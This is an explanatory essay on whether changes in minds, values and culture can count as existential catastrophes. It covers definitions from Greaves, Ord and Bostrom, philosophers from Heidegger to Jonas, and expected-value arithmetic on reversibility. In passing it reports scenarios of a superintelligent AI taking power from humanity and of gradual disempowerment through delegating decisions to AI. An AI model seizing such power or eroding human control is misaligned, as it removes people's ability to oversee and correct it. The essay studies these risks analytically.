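# Whether psychological and cultural dynamics belong in existential risk analysis

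## What does existential risk analysis study, and where could minds and cultures enter it?

Existential risk analysis is the study of events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. It draws on philosophy, the natural sciences and policy research. The field is still small, with a few dedicated centres such as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge. Its usual subjects are asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions, climate change, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI). Most of these could kill a great many people. Some researchers also worry about changes in how people think, what they value and how they live together, but researchers disagree about whether such changes belong in the analysis.

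### The basic terms

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity or a comparably bad and lasting loss of its future prospects. An existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe, so humanity could live with a high existential risk for a century and come through unharmed.

The second half of the first definition matters most for minds and cultures because it includes cases where people survive. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks what else would be about as bad as premature extinction ("premature" because the heat death of the universe will eventually end humanity anyway). Her examples include a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a small population at subsistence level, with advanced civilization never returning, and a totalitarian regime that uses new technology to take permanent control of the whole world, so that most people who live afterwards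 live very badly. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, distinguishes extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization is intact but "locked into a terrible form". Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a catastrophe in which a superintelligent AI takes power from humanity and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves *Homo sapiens* much as people have conserved giant pandas. Philosophers dispute the exact wording of the definition, such as whether it should refer to lost value or lost potential, but the main alternatives to a pure extinction definition all aim to cover cases like these.

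Some sources use a narrower sense of existential risk that covers only human extinction. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which the US Congress passed in 2022, defines it as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction (quoted in Pielke, *Global Existential Risks*). Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) use the same narrow meaning in the RAND Corporation's report on these risks. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, acknowledges the wider sense but limits his review to what could kill everyone. Under the Act's definition, a permanent world dictatorship is not an existential risk, however much its subjects suffer. Part of the disagreement over culture is therefore about what the term means, and a reader who adopts the Act's definition settles that part before looking at any evidence.

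A global catastrophe is very serious harm on a world scale, from which humanity may well recover. There is no agreed threshold. ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions one proposal of ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage, and another of a tenth of the world's population. The 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 percent of everyone alive, which meets the lower threshold but not the higher one. It was not an existential catastrophe, because humanity recovered. The death toll alone does not determine whether a catastrophe is existential. A war that killed most people on Earth would not be one if the survivors rebuilt and their descendants had as good a future as before.

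Some critics find this ordering repellent. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter in the book *Calamity Theory*, criticizes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition of existential risk much of the field uses. Under his scheme, mass suffering that humanity survives belongs to a less serious category, and genocide cannot be an existential risk because it strikes one group and not the whole species. The criticism has some force as a complaint about what deserves attention, but it does not make recoverable losses any harder to distinguish from final ones.

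### Where the cause lies, and what humanity loses

People who argue about the scope of the field often contrast external dangers with internal ones. In the external framing, the danger is the physical destruction of people or of the systems that keep them alive, while in the internal framing it is the decay of minds, values or cultures, even if people survive. The contrast is ambiguous because "external" and "internal" can describe either where the cause lies or what humanity loses.

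Writers differ on which causes of risk count as external. *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) describes a long-term shift in the worries that World Economic Forum members and stakeholders report in its risk surveys, away from external threats such as particular viruses or terrorism and towards risks that people create for themselves through poor governance and short-termism. ÓhÉigeartaigh divides causes into exogenous ones, which are broadly unrelated to human activity, and endogenous ones, which human activity brings about or closely shapes. Under his definition, terrorism is endogenous, and so are natural pandemics, because contact between people does so much to spread them.

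Most of the estimated risk also falls in ÓhÉigeartaigh's endogenous category. He cites a calculation, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that puts the chance of extinction from exogenous causes below one in 870,000 per year, or about one in 8,700 per century. Ord estimates the chance of existential catastrophe from all causes over the coming century at about one in six. ÓhÉigeartaigh warns that Ord's figure involves some guesswork and that the calculation based on the past may not account for how fragile modern civilization is. Even if both figures are far off, nearly all of the risk that worries these researchers involves human action. That does not make the risk psychological or cultural, since people can cause an industrial accident without any change in their values. A narrower and more useful question is whether some belief, value or shared habit is the main cause of the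 catastrophe.

Separating that question from the question of loss gives four kinds of case.

| | **People die, or lose what keeps them alive** | **People survive but lose their prospects** |
|---|---|---|
| **The cause lies outside minds and cultures** | An asteroid strikes the Earth | A regime takes power by force and nobody ever overthrows it |
| **The cause lies in minds or cultures** | A cult releases a pathogen | A population willingly gives up its capacity to govern itself |

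The leading explanation for the mass extinction 66 million years ago is the impact of an asteroid ten kilometres across. Human psychology and culture played no part in the damage it did.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese group with a near-apocalyptic ideology, is a partial precedent for the cult. It tried to turn anthrax into a weapon and carried out nerve agent attacks. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, it wanted to wipe out everyone except its own several thousand members. It came nowhere near succeeding, but the case shows why the cause and the loss need separate treatment. A doctrine led the group to attempt harm as physical as an asteroid strike.

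Greaves gives a good example of the imposed regime in a thought experiment she calls "Secret lock-in". A dictatorship takes over the world and life becomes grim for nearly everyone. People organise a resistance and go on hoping, but powerful AI technology has made the regime impossible to remove, and only its inner core knows this. The population's values are intact, and people want their freedom back as much as they ever did. The case fits neither framing well, because it can happen without anyone dying and without minds or cultures decaying.

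In the last cell, people hand their decisions over to a ruler, a party or a machine without being forced, because it is easier. After some generations, hardly anyone has the skill to take those decisions back or sees why they should. Whether this could be as bad as extinction is one of the hardest questions in the dispute.

The rows are divided less precisely than the columns. A regime that seizes the world also involves psychology, because someone must first want to rule it. It is in the upper row because force keeps it in power whatever its subjects believe. The same regime would belong in the lower row if the explanation focused on a doctrine that drove its rulers to seize power.

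### Cause, weakened response, outcome

The table sorts whole catastrophes, but a change in minds or culture is usually only part of one. Such a change can be a cause that starts a catastrophe, a weakened response that hinders the defense against a catastrophe something else started, or an outcome that is itself the catastrophe.

Minds and cultures could also weaken humanity's response to a threat, which is perhaps their least familiar role. For humans to go extinct, a catastrophe would have to reach almost all of the many environments they live in, and, as ÓhÉigeartaigh notes, people would also have to fail to learn about the threat and respond to it. His example is material, a planet recovering from nuclear war that might not find the resources to divert an asteroid. Attitudes could have a similar effect. In his preface to the volume by Beard and colleagues, the astronomer Martin Rees complains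 that slow-moving catastrophes do not engage the public, and that politicians have little incentive to deal with distant threats unless voters demand it.

The loss of public trust can illustrate all three roles. (The scenarios are invented, to show how the roles differ, and are no evidence that any of this is likely.)

Suppose first that a loss of trust helps cause a nuclear launch. The citizens of two nuclear-armed states stop believing anything the other side promises, and they elect leaders who campaign on withdrawing from arms control treaties. Inspections end, and each government assumes the worst about the other's intentions. When a false alarm occurs, one government launches its weapons, where it would once have telephoned the other.

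Now suppose that the two states are at peace and a laboratory accident releases an engineered virus. A vaccine exists, but large numbers of people refuse it and ignore quarantine rules because they think health officials are lying to them. Their distrust weakens the response to a virus it did not create or release, so an outbreak that the authorities could have contained keeps spreading.

In the last version, trust declines without a war or a virus until people can no longer agree on basic facts, keep agreements with strangers or hold a government to account. Every attempt to rebuild institutions fails because nobody trusts the people leading it. If this lasted for as long as there were people, and made their future about as bad as having none, the loss of trust would itself be the catastrophic outcome. Both conditions are demanding, and a century of misery and suspicion would not meet them.

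A person can consistently accept one of these roles and reject another. Someone who uses the definition in the US Act can agree that distrust might start a war or ruin a quarantine, but will still deny that distrust could be an existential catastrophe by itself, since everyone would still be alive. Someone else might think a permanent loss of self-government is as bad as extinction but doubt that distrust makes pandemics much deadlier, perhaps because suspicious citizens sometimes catch a government that is lying. The roles also need different kinds of support. Claims about causes and weakened responses concern cause and effect, so history and experiments can provide evidence on them, at least in principle. The claim about outcomes also needs a value judgement and some reason to think the damage would be permanent.

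One trait can play more than one role in existential risk. Ideological fanaticism combines certainty about one's doctrine, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a readiness to use any means. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* discusses fanatics' tendency to welcome conflict, which would make fanaticism a cause of risk. It also discusses their tendency to resist further reflection and entrench their present values, which points towards an outcome in which those values become permanent. Evidence that fanatics start wars would not show that they could fix the world's values permanently.

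### Risk factors and lock-in

A risk factor is a condition that makes an existential catastrophe more likely but is not itself one, just as smoking makes several diseases more likely but is not a disease. Nuclear war fits this definition, as ÓhÉigeartaigh sees it, because he thinks it is unlikely to cause extinction directly but expects it to damage the world's ability to meet other threats. In the invented examples, distrust is a risk factor when it helps to start the war and when it spoils the quarantine, but not when it is itself the catastrophe. Estimating how much a risk factor raises the probability of catastrophe is a separate and harder problem.

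Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, that has become extremely hard to reverse. Forethought applies the term to events after which a distribution of power, values or institutions becomes "effectively permanent". The term is neutral, since a world could in principle lock in a decent constitution. Lock-in matters here because permanence separates an existential catastrophe from a terrible period of history. Extinction is permanent by nature, but people may be able to reverse a cultural change, so anyone who treats such a change as the outcome needs to explain what would stop them from changing back.

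People living through a lock-in might not be able to tell. Greaves points out that an observer shortly after a totalitarian takeover could not know for certain that it would last, and in her thought experiment the population may never find out that it is permanent. Analysts can still discuss the risk beforehand. If a certain kind of takeover would very probably be permanent, making it less likely reduces existential risk, whether or not anyone could later confirm that it was permanent.

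### Biases about extinction

The psychology of existential risk can also mean the study of how people judge these catastrophes. Schubert (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, reported experiments he ran with Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber. They asked participants to compare three outcomes, which were no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. A large majority saw a bigger difference in badness between the first two outcomes than between the last two. When the researchers reminded participants that humanity could recover from the loss of 80 percent, significantly more of them saw the bigger difference between the last two, and a clear majority did when told that the future would be extraordinarily long and good if humanity survived.

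These results concern how people think about a catastrophe, while the dispute over minds and cultures is about what might produce a catastrophe or be one. People could be biased in judging extinction even if neither minds nor cultures posed any danger. Such a bias is relevant to the dispute only if it leads voters or governments to neglect a defense they would otherwise have built, in which case it counts as a weakened response.

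## Where does the idea come from that humanity could survive and still be lost?

The internal framing is older than existential risk analysis. European philosophers and novelists developed it between the 1930s and the 1970s, after one or both world wars, and those writing after 1945 also had the nuclear bomb in mind. They asked how people could go on living but lose what makes human life worth continuing. Their answers were quite different, and they rarely estimated how likely anything was.

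### The danger if the bombs never fall

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger's Memorial Address (1955), printed in *Discourse on Thinking*, is a clear early statement of this idea. He gave the speech in his home town of Messkirch at a celebration of the composer Conradin Kreutzer, but soon turned from music to other subjects.

Heidegger distinguished two ways of thinking. Calculative thinking takes conditions as given and works out how to use them for some purpose. Planners and researchers think this way, with or without numbers. Meditative thinking asks what things mean. Heidegger considered both legitimate, but he thought modern people were avoiding the second. They deny this and point to all the research being done, which he considered only more calculation. In his account, the habit developed as Europeans, from the seventeenth century on, came to see nature as "a gigantic gasoline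 station", an energy source for industry.

Heidegger then discussed a remark by the American chemist Stanley, who had told a meeting of Nobel Prize winners that summer that chemists would soon be able to change living substance at will. Heidegger saw a coming assault on human life and human nature in this, and he thought the hydrogen bomb mattered little by comparison. Near the end he said that a far greater danger than nuclear annihilation threatens precisely when the danger of a third world war has passed. Technology could dazzle people so thoroughly that they accept calculation as the only way of thinking. Humanity would then have thrown away its special nature as a meditative being.

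Heidegger's conclusion depends on that premise about what humans are, which he asserts more than he argues for. The ranking is also odd, because a war that killed everyone would destroy the meditative being too. Perhaps he meant that giving up one's nature is worse than having it taken away, but he does not say why.

Heidegger's image for the loss is milder than his conclusion. He says thoughtless people let their capacity to think lie fallow, and only ground that could still bear a crop can lie fallow. This suggests that a later generation could start thinking again. His remedy also implies that recovery is possible. He recommended using technical devices while staying free enough to let go of them, an attitude he called "releasement". If people can leave a condition by thinking differently, it is not permanent, and so it is not an existential catastrophe, which has to be lasting.

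Heidegger's *The Question Concerning Technology*, a lecture from 1953, gives a fuller account of the mechanism. "Enframing" is his name for the outlook in which everything appears as stock, ready to be ordered up. A forest appears as timber and a river as water power. The person giving the orders feels like lord of the earth, but people also come to the point of being stock themselves. An employer who lists staff as a resource beside fuel and floor space is a mild example. Heidegger wrote that the threat "has already affected man in his essence". By this account, he was describing a present condition rather than a risk, which may still not happen. He also expected a "saving power" to grow out of the same danger, so he did not think the outcome was settled.

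*Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI* (Thomson, 2025) extends this analysis to genome engineering and generative AI. Other readers distrust the analysis because Heidegger supported Nazism, and the Memorial Address gives them some reason to. Much of the address laments the loss of roots in a native soil, and Heidegger thought that Germans who sat at home with radio and television were often more homeless than those who had been driven out. But a reader can reject this nostalgia and still share his worry about calculation, which does not depend on anyone having a homeland.

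### People outgrown by their own products

Günther Anders and Hans Jonas, both Jewish, had studied with Heidegger and left Germany after the Nazis came to power. Each took up the worry but justified it differently.

Anders agreed that technology changes people but denied that they had a fixed nature for it to damage. According to Bolin's *Unworldliness* (2024), Anders started from how poorly equipped humans are. A migratory bird knows its route from birth, while a human infant is born helpless, with weak instincts and no particular world that suits it. Anders concluded that artificiality is the only nature humans have, since they must build their own world on top of the one they find and can always rebuild it.

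That freedom also makes people easy to reshape. Anders thought that industry produced a type of human, along with machines and goods, and could alter this human's needs. In *The Obsolescence of the Human*, published in German in 1956, he described "Promethean shame", the sense of inadequacy people feel before their own inventions. (Prometheus, in Greek myth, stole fire from the gods for humanity.) Engineers can redesign a machine for its task, but the person beside it, who is slow, mortal and born rather than designed, begins to judge himself by the machine's standard. *Prometheanism*, an introduction to Anders with a translation of his essay on this shame, relates it to feelings of obsolescence and solitude. RealClearBooks' *The Best Books of 2025* (2025), which lists the first English edition of *The Obsolescence of the Human*, highlights another of his terms, "cozification", for the way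 something alien can seem familiar, and the reviewer gives the flattery of chatbots as an example.

Anders campaigned against nuclear weapons for much of his life and did not treat the bomb as the lesser danger. He thought industrial society led people blindly to manufacture their own destruction. In one of his fables, a gnome "cures" a blind man by making him blind to his blindness. For Anders, the change in minds helps cause catastrophe and also weakens the response to it, because people who cannot take in what they are making will not stop making it. Since he expects an altered humanity to lead to a dead one, he doesn't have to show that the two are equally bad, but he does need evidence, which a fable cannot provide, that a failure of imagination makes nuclear war more likely.

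### A duty to those who come later

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, Jonas asked what people owe to future generations. He observed that older moral philosophers assumed the human condition was fixed and human actions had only short-range effects. Nuclear weapons, environmental destruction and genetic engineering, he argued, had made both assumptions false. *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, another chapter of Schuster and Woods's *Calamity Theory*, explains his argument that evolution has produced beings who can bear responsibility, and that they have a duty to preserve that capacity. Jonas concluded that there ought always to be a world fit for people to live in, and that its inhabitants ought to be "worthy of the human name". Humanity could therefore survive in a habitable world and still not meet the second requirement, if people lost the capacity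 for responsibility.

Jonas's step from capacity to duty is open to challenge. Only people who exist can keep promises, but it does not follow that anyone must ensure there are always people to make them. Jonas needs a further premise, that responsibility is good and a world without it would be worse, and a reader who accepts that premise hardly needs the rest of his argument. It is also unclear who would judge whether people are "worthy of the name", though Jonas demanded less than that phrase suggests, since he denied any duty to perfect humanity or to end all suffering.

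He also refused to settle the question by future people's wishes, because those wishes "can be of our own making". If one generation could raise the next to enjoy anything, the younger generation's enjoyment would not show that it had been treated well. Two British writers had already imagined such a generation.

### Contentment and control

Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) describes a World State that grows its citizens in bottles, assigns them to castes before birth and trains them in their sleep to like their place. A drug called soma relieves any remaining sadness, and hardly anyone wants a different life. When an outsider named John protests, Mustapha Mond, one of the state's Controllers, concedes that they gave up great art, free science and religion for stability, but says stability was worth the loss. John still wants the right to be unhappy. Huxley gave the Controller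 good arguments, and a reader who thinks that a life goes well whenever the person living it is satisfied will struggle to answer them. This contented subjection is frightening only to someone who believes that freedom or truth matters even for people who do not miss it.

In his 1943 book *The Abolition of Man*, C. S. Lewis argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is a power that some people exercise over others by means of nature. He applied this to generations, each of which shapes the next and pushes back against what it inherited. He feared that if one generation learned to use eugenics and scientific conditioning to make its descendants whatever it pleased, all later generations would have less power, however good their machines. A few planners would hold most of the dominant generation's power. They would have set aside traditional morality as one more thing to engineer,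 so they would have no standard to choose by and would follow whatever impulses nature had given them.

Lewis's claim about the planners is doubtful. They could keep some moral beliefs while changing others, as reformers do, and having natural causes does not make sympathy a bad guide. His point about one generation's power over later ones holds even without that claim.

Huxley's World State combines both fears, but each can apply without the other. Suppose a generation made all its descendants brave, kind and curious, and unable to become anything else. They might not live in anything like the World State, but Lewis's objection would apply in full, because one generation would have decided for all the others. Only Huxley's fear would apply if people slid into comfortable dependence without anyone planning it, and their grandchildren could still get out if they wanted to.

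Totalitarian governments tried to remake people by force. Hannah Arendt, whom *Endgame Philosophy* quotes, thought that their ideologies aimed at "the transformation of human nature itself" and that the concentration camps were their laboratories. The governments she had in mind did not find a way to make such a change permanent, but Lewis thought that science might provide one.

### Losing the will to continue

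Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, worried that people might stop trying. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955 after his death, he argued that evolution becomes aware of itself in human beings. People, unlike animals, can ask whether the effort of living is worthwhile, and may decide that it is not. If they became convinced that everything they built would come to nothing, they would stop trying and human progress would end, whatever their material resources. Teilhard took this as a reason to believe that the universe must offer humanity an open future, but that does not follow, because a belief can be necessary for morale and still be false.

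Some evidence also counts against the psychological claim. The Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard wrote in 1843 that life would be empty and comfortless if oblivion awaited every generation, and he turned to faith in response. According to Schuster and Woods, Friedrich Nietzsche accepted that the sun would die and humanity with it, and affirmed life anyway. Many people today accept this too and still have children. A nearer end might affect them differently. Teilhard's fear would then describe a weakened response to the threat, because people who have given up on the future have little reason to defend it.

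### The same worry about AI

Nir Eisikovits, a philosopher at UMass Boston, applied the internal framing to AI some months after ChatGPT appeared. In *The 'existential danger' from AI isn't like an atomic bomb*, Eisikovits (2023) calls the danger existential "in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense", meaning that the species survives but its way of life is poorer. He argues that people keep their judgement by using it, and that they are likely to get worse at making decisions, such as whom to hire and who should get a loan, as they hand more of them over to algorithms. Recommendation engines also replace lucky discoveries with predictions, and if ChatGPT ends the student essay, teachers will lose a key tool for teaching critical thinking.

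Eisikovits also argued that AI was nowhere near able to do damage on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war. That claim, about the systems of mid-2023, has dated badly, but his argument about judgement does not depend on it. He does not need Heidegger's premise either, because he speaks only of abilities that people consider essential to being human. This makes his conclusion more modest. He describes a poorer way of life, which is not nearly as bad as extinction, and he gives no reason to think that people could not recover their skills with practice.

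### What remains without a fixed human essence

One objection to the idea that we could lose our humanity is that humans have no essence to lose. The philosopher Ray Brassier, whose work Schuster and Woods discuss, denies that people must respect a delicate balance between what they are given and what they make of it. He asks what is reasonable about accepting birth, suffering and death as "ineluctable facts". He sees no principle that forbids people from improving their condition by re-engineering themselves.

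This weakens Heidegger's speech and Jonas's phrase about a humanity worthy of the name the most. Heidegger had a partial defense. In *The Question Concerning Technology*, he denied that the essence of technology is a common type, as "treeness" is for oaks and birches. He said the essence of a house or a state is the way it holds sway, develops and decays. A translator's note to Heidegger's *The Turning* (1962) explains the essence of man similarly, as a "dwelling in openness" that people achieve through language and thinking. An essence of this kind is not a list of biological traits. But Heidegger still singled out one way of living as the properly human one, and redefining "essence" does not justify that choice.

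Anders is in a better position. If people have no nature except the ability to remake their world, then that ability is what they can lose. Lewis's argument about generations assumes only that later people should have some say in what they become, although his wider defense of traditional morality assumes much more. Schuster and Woods give Brassier a similar answer, that people may change the human condition but not in a way that rules out changing it again. These arguments still rest on the value judgement that it is bad for people to lose the power to change course, but they don't require a fixed human essence. They also turn a vague worry about humanity into a more definite one about lock-in. A future that looked very strange to us would not count as lost on these grounds if the people in it could still change it.

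Only some of the tradition's claims can be tested. Eisikovits's is the easiest, because researchers can compare people who delegate decisions with people who do not. Researchers could also study whether people who expect the world to end soon save or plan less, which would give some evidence about Teilhard's claim, and they could use surveys to look for the shame that Anders described.

Heidegger's central claim is much harder to test. He said that people in flight from thinking will deny it, so a sincere denial counts as a symptom. Anders's description of a man blind to his own blindness raises the same problem. Both may have been right, since people do miss their own failings, but a doubter has little way to challenge a claim if doubt counts as evidence for it. No experiment could settle whether Jonas's duty exists, or whether the citizens of the World State have lost anything that matters.

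### The complaint in *Calamity Theory*

Schuster and Woods think that existential risk researchers have overlooked existentialist thought entirely. They report never having seen an interview or essay in the field that discusses what "existential" means. Researchers use the word to mean that humanity's existence is at stake, while existentialist philosophers use it to describe the situation of a person who has to make sense of a life that will end. Schuster and Woods's complaint goes beyond terminology, so renaming the field would not resolve it.

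*Endgame Philosophy* argues that genocide is an existential matter because its perpetrators try to eliminate some ways of being human permanently. It quotes the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who points out that Indigenous peoples have already survived the ecosystem collapse, relocation and cultural disintegration that others fear from climate change.

Schuster and Woods would also give up the ambition to escape the human condition. They read Nick Bostrom as wanting humanity to become posthuman eventually, and they object that people care for one another partly because they are fragile and will die. Some researchers have proposed pervasive surveillance to stop dangerous individuals, but Schuster and Woods want new forms of democracy and consent. They suggest that political theorists might do better to consider a span of roughly a hundred thousand years than all future time.

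That last change would have large effects. Researchers who rank extinction far above other disasters usually do so because it would cut off such a large future, and a shorter horizon shrinks that future. Schuster and Woods reply that extinction is eventually inevitable and that planning on a cosmic scale is a way of denying it. But when a person dies matters even though everyone dies eventually, and the same is true of a species.

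In *Thinking with Whitehead about Existential Risk*, James Burton makes a narrower complaint, which the field could act on more easily. He draws on Alfred North Whitehead, a philosopher who considered processes more basic than things. Burton worries that sorting catastrophes into types encourages researchers to picture each one as an event that either happens or does not, and to neglect how it comes about. An asteroid, for example, is on its path long before it hits, and anyone who hopes to stop it has to pay attention to that path. Burton accepts that listing risks and estimating their probability is useful. Researchers could presumably do that and study processes as well, but he doubts that they would keep the two habits apart for long. His worry is especially relevant to the changes that Heidegger and Anders described, because nobody could say what day they happened.

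## Can a change of values or culture be an existential catastrophe?

Suppose people all over the world hand their decisions over to a ruler, a party or a machine because it is easier, as in the earlier example. After three centuries, hardly anyone knows how to run an institution, although nobody has died early and most people say they are content. If the machines are AI systems, this is gradual disempowerment, a lasting loss of human influence without a sudden takeover. Jonas would probably have thought these people had lost what made them worthy of the human name. Whether the handover is an existential catastrophe depends on the definition, and researchers have proposed several.

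### Extinction only

If only extinction counts as an existential catastrophe, the handover is not one, because everyone is still alive. A change of belief could still cause extinction. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, considers the possibility that people will one day become "illuminated" and commit collective suicide or stop having children, as supporters of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement hope. He thinks this very unlikely. He also says it would be a disaster only if people were wrong to believe that not existing is better, so even here the verdict depends on whether the new belief was true.

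Extinction is also hard to define. Greaves notes that it need not be a catastrophe if *Homo sapiens* evolves into another species, or if its descendants live well on other planets after the Earth becomes uninhabitable. Her best version of the definition is therefore the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

Greaves's version refers to sentient life, so a social change could count as extinction even if nobody attacked anyone. An entry on dystopia on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, draws on Bostrom's work to describe one such change, in which people outsource more and more activity to AI agents or digital copies of human minds. If computers cannot be conscious, or if competition favours minds that work without feelings, the result could be a busy, advanced society in which nobody experiences anything. Its members might still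 insist that their lives were worth living.

### Bostrom's whimpers and crunches

Bostrom's 2002 paper also contains a much broader definition. An existential risk is one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted these outcomes into four categories:

- In a bang, intelligent life dies out in a relatively sudden disaster.
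- In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into posthumanity, meaning beings with far greater capacities than people have now.
- In a shriek, posthumanity arrives but realises only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilization evolves, gradually and irrevocably, until the things we value have disappeared or almost disappeared.

The last of these seems to fit cultural decay, and one of Bostrom's examples is the erosion of core values by evolution. If beings can copy themselves, those that devote all their resources to copying will leave more descendants than those that also devote some to friendship or music, and friendship and music may eventually disappear. In a related scenario, colonists race across space, and the winners are those that put all their resources into launching more probes. Bostrom thought it might be impossible to stop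 such a process once it started, so the only workable defense might be to prevent it from starting.

But a whimper can only happen to a posthuman civilization, and the people in the handover are ordinary humans. If their case belongs anywhere in the scheme, it is a crunch. One of Bostrom's crunches is a world government or some other static social arrangement that stops technological progress. He imagines a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that dominates the world and prevents revolt through advanced surveillance or mind control, and he gives *Brave New World* as an example. He adds that a world government may not be necessary, since progress has stood still or gone backwards in many places for long periods.

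Changes in values and social order were already part of existential risk analysis in Bostrom's founding paper. He thought crunches much less probable than bangs, but he gave a substantial probability to shrieks, which include a stable world government that acts on mistaken religious or ethical convictions.

He also excluded anything humanity could recover from. His examples include a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade and a stifling cultural or religious era like the "dark ages", even a worldwide one, if it eventually passes.

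Bostrom revised the scheme in 2013. Cremer and Kemp (2021) describe the new version in *Democratising Risk*, a critique they wrote while working at existential risk centres in Oxford and Cambridge. It defines four types of catastrophe in relation to technological maturity, the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Humanity may die out before reaching maturity. It may stagnate, because civilization collapses for good, collapses repeatedly or levels off. It may reach maturity in an irredeemably flawed form, or reach maturity and come to ruin later.

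Under this scheme, the handover is an existential catastrophe if technology stops developing for good. If technology reaches maturity without human direction, the result might still be a flawed realization. The reason for the first verdict is odd, because it has nothing to do with people losing the ability to govern themselves. A different culture could govern itself well and decide that it has enough technology. Cremer and Kemp point out that people could live like this for a billion years, sustainably and equitably, and Bostrom's definition would still put their future in the same class as near-term extinction in a nuclear war. They suspect that many people would find this counterintuitive, and they are probably right.

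### Dystopias that people hate, impose or want

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which means "getting locked into a bad set of futures". His definition leaves out technological maturity. A cultural change could destroy that potential by producing an unrecoverable dystopia. According to the EA Forum's entry, Ord classifies dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them.

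In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants the society they live in. The entry borrows an example from the writer Scott Alexander, in which a society has two rules. The first is that everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and the second is that if anyone breaks either rule, everyone else must unite to kill that person. All the citizens hate the system, but the first one to stop will die. Their values are healthy, but they can't coordinate to end the system because each expects the others to enforce the rules.

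In an enforced dystopia, some people want the system and impose it on the rest, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The entry suggests North Korea as a stable local example. Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that a "world in chains" may still sound technologically impossible, but that it would not take much change in present trends to make it possible.

In a desired dystopia, most people want the system they live in. The entry's example, the society without consciousness, is awkward because it is unclear that anyone there would want anything. The handover is a better example because its people would vote for their way of life if votes were still held.

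These cases differ in whether the people living in them want them to end. Alexander's citizens and the subjects of a tyranny both want to get out, but the citizens need a way to act together and the subjects need a weakness in the regime. In a desired dystopia nobody wants to leave, so it could last longer than a tyranny. But there may also be no police to stop the first person who changes her mind.

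### The narrow escape hatch

How much humanity must lose before its potential is destroyed depends on what "potential" means. One natural reading is the value of the best future still possible. Greaves tests this reading with a case she calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A totalitarian regime takes over the world, and its structure and technology make it highly likely to last until humanity dies out, but people still have around a 1 percent chance of overthrowing it.

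The best possible future is about as good as it was before the takeover, because people might escape and then do everything right. On this reading, then, the takeover has not drastically reduced humanity's potential, and it is not an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds that unacceptable. A 1 percent chance of escape is welcome, but it does not stop the takeover from being a disaster of the relevant kind. (Taken literally, the reading might exclude even extinction, since a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle put humanity back together.)

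The reading would be even less useful for assessing cultural change. A few people could in principle start governing themselves again and persuade the others, however far the handover had gone, so the best possible future would always remain open.

Potential could also mean how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible course of action. Greaves rejects this reading too, because many of the catastrophes people worry about are catastrophes because nobody expects humanity to act well. In the handover example, people acting as well as they could would take their decisions back, so on this reading their potential is untouched, even though their failure to take those decisions back is the only thing that has gone wrong.

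Greaves concludes that the sensible way to understand potential is as expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by how probable each one is. An existential catastrophe is then an event that brings about the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. In symbols, with *V* for the value of the future, an event *C* is an existential catastrophe if

E[*V*] − E[*V* if *C*] > α × (E[*V*] − E[*V* if *X*])

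where *X* is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity and α is the fraction that counts as large. Greaves says that α might be 90 percent but that 50 percent would also be reasonable.

She prefers to read "if *C*" causally. A survey showing that hardly anyone could still run an institution would be terrible news, but the survey would not have caused the loss.

### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, the expected value of the future is 100, extinction is 0, and a loss above 80 counts as existential. The handover leaves a future worth 5 unless people reverse it, and a reversal would restore the full 100.

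With a 1 percent chance of reversal, the expected value is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5, or 5.95. The loss is 94.05, so the handover is an existential catastrophe. With a 60 percent chance of reversal, the expected value is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 5, or 62. The loss is 38, so the handover is not an existential catastrophe. The chance of reversal that separates the two cases depends on the threshold for loss. For a threshold of 80, it is just under 16 percent.

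| Chance of reversal | Expected value | Loss | Existential at a threshold of 50? | At 80? | At 90? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.95 | 94.05 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | 14.5 | 85.5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 30% | 33.5 | 66.5 | Yes | No | No |
| 60% | 62 | 38 | No | No | No |

The societies in the top and bottom rows have the same habits and the same contentment, and differ only in their prospects of recovery. The argument therefore depends mainly on reversibility. Severity matters too, since a change that left a future worth 30 would not reach the threshold of 80 even if it were permanent. But showing that a cultural change would last is much harder than describing one that would be terrible if it did.

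A 1 percent chance of reversal is also a stronger assumption than it sounds, because it covers the whole future. If people instead had an independent 1 percent chance of recovering in each century, they would have a 63 percent chance of doing so within ten thousand years and a better than 99 percent chance within fifty thousand. For a cultural change to be so unlikely ever to be reversed, something must keep the chance of recovery close to zero century after century, or humanity must die out before it recovers. Bostrom's world government could prevent recovery through surveillance or mind control, whereas the handover, as described so far, relies only on habit.

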